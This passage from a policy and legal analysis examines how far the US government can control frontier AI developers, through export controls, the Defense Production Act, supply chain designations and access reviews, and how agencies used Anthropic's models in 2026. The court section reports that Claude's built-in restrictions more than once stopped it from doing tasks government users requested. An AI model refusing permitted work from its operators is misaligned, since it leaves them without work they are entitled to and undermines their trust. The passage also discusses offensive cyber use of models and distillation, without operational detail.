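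The charge comes from the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on June 26 that events had proved that the order established an involuntary preapproval system. Thierer also called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lutnick's own wording helps their case. When he announced the end of the export controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

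| Subject | Under the June order | In practice, according to letters and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that pass a secret cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models that present a national security risk |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | About a month of GPT-5.6 previews, then 13 days of limited release |
| Partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Officials approved about 20 companies for GPT-5.6 and listed who could use Mythos 5 |
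| Licensing | The order authorizes none | Commerce required export licenses for two models from June 12, and lifted the last controls on June 30 |

Much depends on what counts as a license. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to apply for permission and meet a standard. The regulator can refuse, and the company faces penalties if it sells the drug anyway. American AI policy in 2026 has some of these features, since it includes a standard, though a secret one, and officials have narrowed and delayed releases. But no law requires a developer to submit a model for review, and the penalties Lutnick threatened were for breaking export controls, not for skipping a review.

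"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but whether it describes a lasting system is less certain. The White House's claim that companies alone decide the scope of a release is harder to defend, because Lutnick had attached a list of permitted users to a letter less than two weeks earlier.

The best test would be for a company to release a covered model without first offering it for review. The program would be voluntary in practice if officials left the company alone, but another letter from Commerce would prove Conner right. Few companies are likely to try this after June.

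## Whether a government needs access in order to take control

Five kinds of US law could give officials some power over a frontier AI developer, and four of them don't require anyone in government to have seen an unreleased model. But these laws mostly let officials restrict a model or get it ahead of other customers, and none lets the president take over a company.

| Legal power | What officials can do with it | What they must show | Usable without seeing inside a developer? |
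|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, and perhaps force a company to accept new ones | A national defense need | Yes, for a product on sale |
| Export controls | Require a license before foreigners get a model | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an "emerging" technology | Yes |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | Yes |
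| Supply chain risk designation | Remove a company's products from government systems | A risk of sabotage or manipulation | Yes |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Forbid an inventor to publish | A patent application whose disclosure might harm national security | No, because officials learn of the invention from the application |

### The Defense Production Act

The main compulsory section of the Defense Production Act of 1950 contains two very different powers, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Agencies routinely use the first to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, for the same product that everyone else buys. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, or lets him allocate its materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government rationed aluminum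 and copper this way during the Korean War and has rarely used the allocation power since.

The government's legal position weakens as its demand moves away from what the company already sells. Rozenshtein was writing in February 2026, after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. If officials wanted Claude without the contract's limits on military use, they could say they were buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product. A demand to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. A federal regulation lets companies refuse orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard training decisions as expression.

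The government would face the same difficulty with a purely internal model. Nobody can buy it, so its developer could argue that it doesn't supply the model. The government might reply that the allocation power covers services and facilities as well as goods, and order the company to run the model for it. No court has settled this. Officials would also have to know that the model existed.

The president has wide discretion to decide whether an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market requires two further findings, that the material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Officials could make both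 findings about computing power from public figures. A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee in April, would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

The act can also give the government access. President Biden's 2023 order to AI developers relied on the act's information-gathering powers and covered training runs, model weights and safety tests. A government that knew little about a developer could therefore demand information before deciding whether to issue an order. So a developer couldn't necessarily keep officials out by refusing voluntary access.

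The act does not, however, authorize the takeover of AI companies that Spencer Ackerman proposed. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining compulsory powers are also temporary. Phillips (2026) reported in September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that the act was due to expire in December, though Trump had cited it as one of the laws that already let him rein in AI. Congress has let the act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, and then revived it.

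### Export controls and is-informed letters

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license for exports of controlled goods, software or technology, including deemed exports to foreigners inside the country. An is-informed letter immediately applies the requirement to one company, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The June letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

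The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The second is a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries. Once officials find such a risk, they review license applications with a presumption of denial.

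Neither ground requires officials to have tested anything. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown questioned much of the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but thought that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. If that is right, officials could have supported the finding without access to the models.

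Commerce can also restrict models it doesn't know about by regulating a whole class of models. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the underlying statute stayed in force. A new rule of this kind could cover internal models, although officials might struggle to enforce it if they didn't know which companies had crossed the threshold.

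### The dispute over interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told the House committee that the June order needed no interagency review. He said is-informed letters differ from licenses and don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global). This is a reasonable defense of the regulation, which says only that the bureau "may inform" a company.

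It is a weaker defense of the statute. Section 4817 requires the president to lead an interagency process, involving those same three departments, to identify emerging technologies. The process must weigh how controls would affect American development and include a public comment period. The Commerce Department may then control technology "identified pursuant to" that process. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the process and whether public models without restrictions had the same abilities.

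The text links interim controls to technology that the process has already identified. The government could argue that these controls would be pointless if officials had to finish a public consultation before imposing one, but a court would have to read an exception into the law to accept that argument. The department would be safer relying on the regulation alone, though it would then have to explain why a risk involving military intelligence in a few countries justified keeping the models from a nurse in Canada.

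### Whether using a hosted model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control: a model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. Weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because whoever has them has the technology. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives them. An output might count as controlled technology if, for example, it contained information needed to develop a regulated cyberweapon. Most outputs contain no such information, so this theory doesn't easily justify blocking all requests from foreigners.

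The June letter controlled access itself, which is the hardest case. A deemed export occurs only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer has received neither. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

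The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. If enough answers let a competitor copy some of a model's abilities, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs. The analogy is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much cheaper and more useful than reconstructing source code.

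In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce doesn't yet have that power. The bill is some evidence of this, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers they think an agency already has.

No court seems to have ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that there was nothing left to decide. The export statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law for suing agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded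 their powers or violated the Constitution.

These arguments apply better to public products than to internal models. Employees who work directly with weights probably receive technology, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay concedes. A letter barring a company's foreign researchers from the weights of an unreleased model would therefore be easier to defend legally than the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. But officials would need to know the model existed before they could write such a letter.

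### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. Intelligence about Chinese hackers could support an emergency declaration even if the government had never inspected an American laboratory.

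The act is better suited to cutting off foreign customers than to controlling a developer. It allows outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of the property of foreigners who took part. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on this act, so judges are likely to be skeptical of another large power that the text doesn't clearly mention.

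The act also bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argues that Fable and its answers qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay presents this exception as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817, the statute that Commerce cited in June, bars the department from controlling technology described in the same exception. Legion's argument could therefore apply to one of the June order's two grounds, even though the order didn't invoke emergency powers.

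### Supply chain risk designations

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency keep a company's products out of the agency's systems and those of its contractors. Congress wrote the laws behind it to prevent sabotage, such as a foreign supplier hiding a back door in a router. The designation gives the government no right to the product. It gives the government control over the company only when the company wants the contracts or fears that other customers will follow the government's example.

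The Pentagon used two such laws against Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on military use. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the laws are separate authorities, with separate lawsuits. The courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the government's measures illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no "articulable basis" to think Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, saying the department "had ample support" for finding a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

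The two laws are worded differently, which may explain part of this. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which could more easily include an American company.

The dispute began over contract terms, not over anything officials had found in an unreleased model. The government's difficulty in seeing inside Claude may have helped its case. At the hearing in Washington, the judges asked both sides about the "black box" nature of Anthropic's model, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Anthropic had told the court that it couldn't control or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). These assurances did not protect Anthropic. Testing shows only how a model behaves at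 the time, so a customer who distrusts the supplier can still worry about the next update.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing. When someone applies for a patent, defense agencies can inspect the application, and if one of them thinks disclosure might harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Those who comply can claim compensation for damage the order causes, including for the government's use of the invention.

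This is the only power on the list that depends on the inventor's own disclosure. It would apply to a new training method that a developer tried to patent, but it has little bearing on model weights, which nobody patents. A company can avoid the risk by keeping its methods as trade secrets, which frontier developers already have commercial reasons to do.

Cleared access can give the government information to classify. Under longstanding classification rules, the government can classify information that it produces or controls, but it can't simply declare a private company's research classified. Once officials have tested a model, they can classify their own assessment of it. Company staff with clearances who have read that assessment may then be unable to discuss it, even to dispute it in public.

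### Why a seizure needs Congress

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to seize the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it. Congress had considered a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947 and rejected it. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power in 1952, but the government told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

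Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who seized an AI laboratory today would probably be close to the weakest position, because Congress let the general requisition power lapse and has not passed a replacement that covers AI. Courts sometimes uphold a president's action even when Congress has been silent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld orders that suspended Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of taking over software companies.

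If officials found a danger by testing a model, a seizure would look more urgent, but *Youngstown* suggests that urgency isn't enough. Truman lost that case despite a war and an imminent strike. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Constitution would then require the government to pay just compensation for what it took.

*Youngstown* protects a laboratory better than it protects a copy of the weights. The government returned the steel mills after the ruling, and a company that loses its building can expect a court to return it too. But officials can copy weights in hours, and a judge who ordered them to delete every copy would have trouble checking that they had. A company that has already handed over its weights may therefore have to settle for money.

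### What happens to secrets that a developer shares

The leading case on trade secrets held by the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide manufacturers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register their products. Monsanto objected when the agency used Monsanto's data to assess competitors' products and planned to disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data.

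| When Monsanto submitted its data | What the law then promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and limits on their use for competitors | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with uses and disclosures set out in advance | No, if the agency followed the law |

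Suppose a developer shows an agency an unreleased model, and the agency promises in writing to keep the design confidential, use it only for a safety review and delete its copy afterwards. The agency then passes the training method to a defense contractor. Like Monsanto in the middle period, the developer would have given up its secret in reliance on an explicit promise, so it would have a good claim for compensation. It might also sue for breach of contract.

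The comparison isn't exact, because Congress made the promise to Monsanto, while an agency would make the promise to the developer. The developer would have to show that the official who signed had authority to bind the government. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't be enough by itself, since it requires confidentiality but creates no rights that companies can enforce.

If the agreement promised confidentiality but didn't limit how the information could be used, an agency could argue that it was free to apply what it had learned to its own operations, as long as it kept the information secret.

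If the developer shows officials the same model with no written terms, perhaps at a hurried meeting after a security scare, its position would be closer to Monsanto's before 1972. A federal law already made it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets without authorization, but the Court said that this law was not a promise to the companies. Without an express promise, Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect its data to stay "inviolate in the hands of EPA". The developer might likewise have no claim, even if officials used its method widely. Showing them the model could also weaken its rights against everyone else, because someone who tells a secret to people with no duty to keep it can lose trade secret protection.

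Monsanto's experience after 1978 shows why companies need to read terms carefully before they sign. Monsanto knew that the new law allowed certain uses of its data, submitted the data anyway to get a registration, and so couldn't complain about those uses later. A developer that accepted a government framework allowing intelligence agencies to use its model might be in the same position.

The developer would have a stronger case if the government compelled access. The Court treated the pesticide registration as a benefit that Monsanto had chosen to seek. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as that kind of benefit. If officials demanded a copy of the weights before a company could sell its model, the company could cite *Horne*, though the government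 would answer that a dangerous AI model is more like a pesticide.

Under *Monsanto*, even a developer that wins usually gets money rather than a court order stopping the government. The Court refused to block the pesticide program because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. That may be adequate for a pesticide maker, but a frontier developer whose training method had reached a rival might have lost its lead by the time a judge set the compensation.

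### What access adds to these powers

Access can give officials better evidence. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because it couldn't point to a basis for fearing sabotage, while the Washington court accepted the Pentagon's record. An agency that had tested a model and recorded the results would be harder to beat in court than one that relied on a rival's complaint. Testing would help officials defend a justified order, but it would also help them find support for one they already wanted to issue.

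Access also helps officials know what to ask for. They can't demand priority use of an internal model they don't know about, and they may ask for too much if they don't know how it works. Knowing more could lead them to issue a narrower order, but it could also help them demand the most valuable part of a developer's work, such as a version with fewer safeguards.

The third advantage is time. Officials who learn of a model a month before release can have a letter and its legal arguments ready by launch. Courts can't easily correct this because they move slowly. Anthropic received the Pentagon's designation in early March, and the appeals court ruled in late September.

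Access doesn't give a government the legal basis for a formal seizure. An agency that tests models under a voluntary agreement gains no right to own the company by doing so. That would change only if Congress passed a law or the developer signed away rights, which is one reason the wording of access agreements matters.

But much of the government's practical power doesn't depend on winning in court. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, said the mere "availability of potential authority" can sometimes get the government what it wants. Kessler was blunter, telling the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order's voluntary program. By Kessler's account, a developer may face control because it refused access, and the government can make the threat without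 having seen the model.

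## Whether access turns into military and intelligence use

In 2026, military and intelligence agencies mostly got frontier models by buying them or by joining a company's partner program. There is little evidence that safety reviews gave them anything they couldn't have got that way. Reviews could matter more for internal models, which nobody can buy, and for models that developers sell only with limits on their use.

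People who expect access to lead to military use think an agency that tests a model for dangers will also find it useful. Its staff will start using the model for their own work, and within a year they would struggle without it. The agency will then have a reason to care who else can use the model, because other users take up computing power and may include the agency's opponents.

### How a test can create demand

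Tests of a model's hacking ability can produce results an intelligence agency would want, because the ability that makes the model dangerous also makes it useful. Most other safety tests, such as checks for bad medical advice, don't. Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An intelligence officer might see the same results that would worry a safety official as a reason to acquire the model.

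Officials who are only shown what a model can do can still conclude that the government should use it. In May, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door live demonstration. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a committee aide who attended as saying it "reinforced the urgency" of ensuring agencies could "access and deploy" the most advanced American models. The aide wanted agencies to use them to find and patch flaws.

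Officials can also learn that a model is useful without testing it. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, agencies across the government were "clamoring for access", according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. An administration official complained to Axios that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and admitted it was working. The demand that a safety test might have created already existed, largely because of the company's own publicity.

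### An agency that both attacks and defends

The NSA is a special case because it both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a router that American hospitals and a foreign defense ministry both use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the hospitals become safer, but the agency loses a way into the ministry. If it says nothing, it can keep spying, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. WannaCry demonstrated this risk in 2017, when the ransomware spread around the world using a leaked NSA tool built on a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for years.

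An agency in this position has a reason to want fewer people to have a model that is good at finding flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each organization with the model has an independent 2% chance per year of finding a particular flaw and getting it fixed. With 50 organizations, the flaw has about a 36% chance of remaining unfixed after a year (0.98⁵⁰). With 120 organizations, the chance drops to about 9%. A purely defensive agency such as CISA would welcome that drop, but the NSA's offensive staff would lose most of the flaws they could have exploited.

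The NSA's director also sets the secret threshold for covered frontier models. No public evidence shows that the agency's own uses for the models have influenced the threshold, but outsiders couldn't tell if they had.

### Which agencies got Mythos

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations and named only 12 of them. The NSA was one of the unnamed organizations, according to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Leaders of the Department of War, which oversees the NSA, were arguing in court at the time that using Anthropic's products endangered national security.

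| Agency | When it reportedly had access | Reported use or terms |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | By April 19 | Unclear in April; offensive operations by June |
| Other parts of the Pentagon | April and May | Finding software flaws |
| British intelligence | By April 19 | Access through the AI Security Institute |
| CISA | About June 10 | Full access, without clear White House rules on use |

By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations", with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). This fits the later account that the agency was testing the model on Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If the report is right, Anthropic helped militarize its own model. The company has refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous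 weapons, but those restrictions don't cover hacking a foreign government's computers.

CISA, whose job is to defend civilian networks, got Mythos about two months after the NSA. A government that mainly wanted the model for defending hospitals and power companies would probably have given it to CISA first. The order isn't conclusive, because the NSA also guards classified networks and it's unclear why CISA got access later.

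The British case is the most direct evidence that a safety tester can pass access on to intelligence agencies. The NSA's British counterparts have said that they got Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, so they didn't need their own agreement with Anthropic. It isn't clear how they use it. They may only help the institute judge the model's hacking skills, which would be sensible, since few civilian testers know as much about hacking. American intelligence agencies could get access in a similar way, because CAISI's agreements with American developers allow evaluators from across the government to take part.

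### The objection to wider access

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it. The White House objected, partly over security concerns that had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, a few unauthorized people from a private online forum gained access to it, according to The Next Web.

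The other reason was that the extra users might slow down the government's work. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive. If capacity had stayed fixed and every organization had used the same amount, going from 50 organizations to 120 would have cut each one's share by 58%. Real use is much less even, and a company can prioritize some customers, so the government's loss might have been far smaller.

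Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web. Without figures for its capacity, outsiders can't judge whether the officials were right.

If the anonymous officials described the motive accurately, this is the clearest case in 2026 of an agency's use of a model giving the government an interest in who else had it. Other users compete with the government for limited computing power, but they don't reduce what it learned from a safety test. The interest came from the government's continuing use of Mythos, though, which it had through Anthropic's partner program rather than a review.

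Two months later, in the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and research, not spying. The promise still gives officials a claim on computing power, which they had worried about losing. The White House also reportedly gained more say over partner lists through Gold Eagle.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for control over Claude grew out of an ordinary purchase. The military began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various operations, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully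 autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's timeline, which is taken from the appeals court's opinion. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation the next day and made it formal on March 3. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

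These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Defense Production Act is for things the country badly needs, while the designation is for products too risky to keep. Anthropic also pointed out in court that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Notice & Comment observed that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. This looks more like an attempt to change Anthropic's mind than a response to a dangerous product.

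A ban on unlawful uses wouldn't have met Anthropic's objection, because some surveillance the company opposes may be legal. For example, an agency might buy location records from data brokers without a warrant and use a model to turn them into profiles of millions of people. The national security memorandum of June 2026 has the same gap. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) but lets the government decide which surveillance is authorized.

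OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified work for "all lawful purposes". Both also claim that their contracts respect the two limits Anthropic insisted on, according to Axios. If they are right, the companies disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide whether a particular use breaks those limits.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. This is a good argument for not buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the government should try to stop others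 from buying.

### The court cases up to December

Judge Lin in California and the appeals court in Washington reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives. Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. The government's lawyers had already retreated from that order, telling her court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

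The Washington majority instead found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges gave weight to how Claude had behaved. Its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disputed whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing overseas military operation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

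This helps explain why Anthropic's assurance that it couldn't switch off a deployed model didn't persuade the court. Even if a company can't reach a model on a military network, the model may still refuse a task because the company trained it to.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's October 2026 report for DefenseScoop. The court hadn't announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

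### How strong dependence was

The Pentagon depended heavily on Claude when the dispute began. The model was built into highly sensitive systems, and a defense official told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good." In April the department was still using Claude under the old terms, without the latest updates.

The Pentagon then found substitutes fairly quickly. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal on August 31. The 180 days ran out on September 2. As of September 11, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October,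 according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It was also starting to use versions of other companies' models tuned for the military.

The Pentagon took about seven months to give up a supplier it had called exceptional, and it could do so because several companies sold models of similar quality. But in April no rival was selling anything like Mythos, and the White House, which had helped to blacklist Anthropic, started looking for a way to bring it back. An agency that depends on a model probably has the strongest reason to seek control when one developer is well ahead of the others.

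Anthropic says the designation it received after refusing the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company still went public successfully in November.

### Buying a model and inspecting it

Buyers and inspectors are easy to confuse because both run tests. When the Pentagon tested possible replacements for Claude, it wanted to know whether they could do the work. CAISI might run some of the same tasks to find out what a criminal could do with the model.

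| | Buying | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To get work done | To learn how dangerous a model is |
| Usual version | A finished product, sometimes tuned for the military | A model close to release, often with weaker safeguards |
| Duration | Months or years | Usually weeks |
| Limits on use | Those in the sales contract | Those in the review agreement, if it has any |

The limits on use matter most here. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, says in the university's *The NSA’s Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026) that contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. Anthropic's two limits existed only because the company had written them into a sales contract. An agency that got the same model through a review, under an agreement that didn't cover operations, could use it without having accepted either limit.

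The best test of whether oversight adds a new route to military use is whether each agency would have had the model anyway. The Pentagon would have had Claude because it was a paying customer. Safety testers were starting to work with Anthropic around the time military use began in 2024, but there is no sign that their work led to that use. The NSA had Mythos by April, more than six weeks before the June order created the 30-day review. Only British intelligence seems to have depended on a testing body, and it might have got the model by asking Anthropic directly.

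On this evidence, reviews have at most widened an existing route to military and intelligence use. But the evidence comes entirely from models that companies were selling or sharing with partners. Companies don't sell or share internal models or the versions without safeguards that they use for research, so cleared access may be the only way for an intelligence agency to learn what these models can do. The June order barely applies to them, so this route is mostly hypothetical for now, but a law that gave officials access to all internal models would open it.

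### Defense and attack

The case for giving agencies these models is strongest in defense. In June a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The model found them in a red-team exercise, in which testers attack their own side's systems to expose weaknesses (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026). If the government had not had access to Mythos, those flaws would have stayed in place, and a foreign intelligence service with a similar model could have found them.

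Civilian agencies also had good reasons to want the model. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, and the model could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. An administration official told Axios that the argument over autonomous weapons did not matter to a department worried about Chinese attacks on the grid.

Critics reply that the same access also helps agencies attack opponents' systems. An agency looking for flaws in its own software will find many that its opponents share, because governments everywhere use the same operating systems, browsers and routers. The model does the same work whether the agency reports a flaw to get it fixed or keeps it for an attack. Outsiders can rarely check which the agency did, since the government publishes little about the flaws its agencies keep.

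This reply weakens the claim that access is harmless if officials ask for it in the name of defense. It doesn't show that agencies should go without the models, because American networks would then be weaker while other countries' hackers improved. Much of the defensive benefit would come from giving the models to CISA, the Energy Department and the companies that run the grid, none of which has the NSA's reasons to leave a flaw unrepaired. Classified systems are a harder case because the NSA is responsible for protecting many of them.

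## What happened when governments gained confidential access elsewhere

Officials have been testing unreleased AI models for only about three years. They have had confidential access to weapons sites, banks, power plants and private messages for much longer, and have used it in very different ways. Useful points of comparison are what officials could see, what other powers they held, and what they did with both.

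| Case | What officials could see | Other powers | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–98 | Weapons sites, records, radio traffic | Inspectors had none, but the US could bomb Iraq | US agencies reportedly collected unrelated intelligence |
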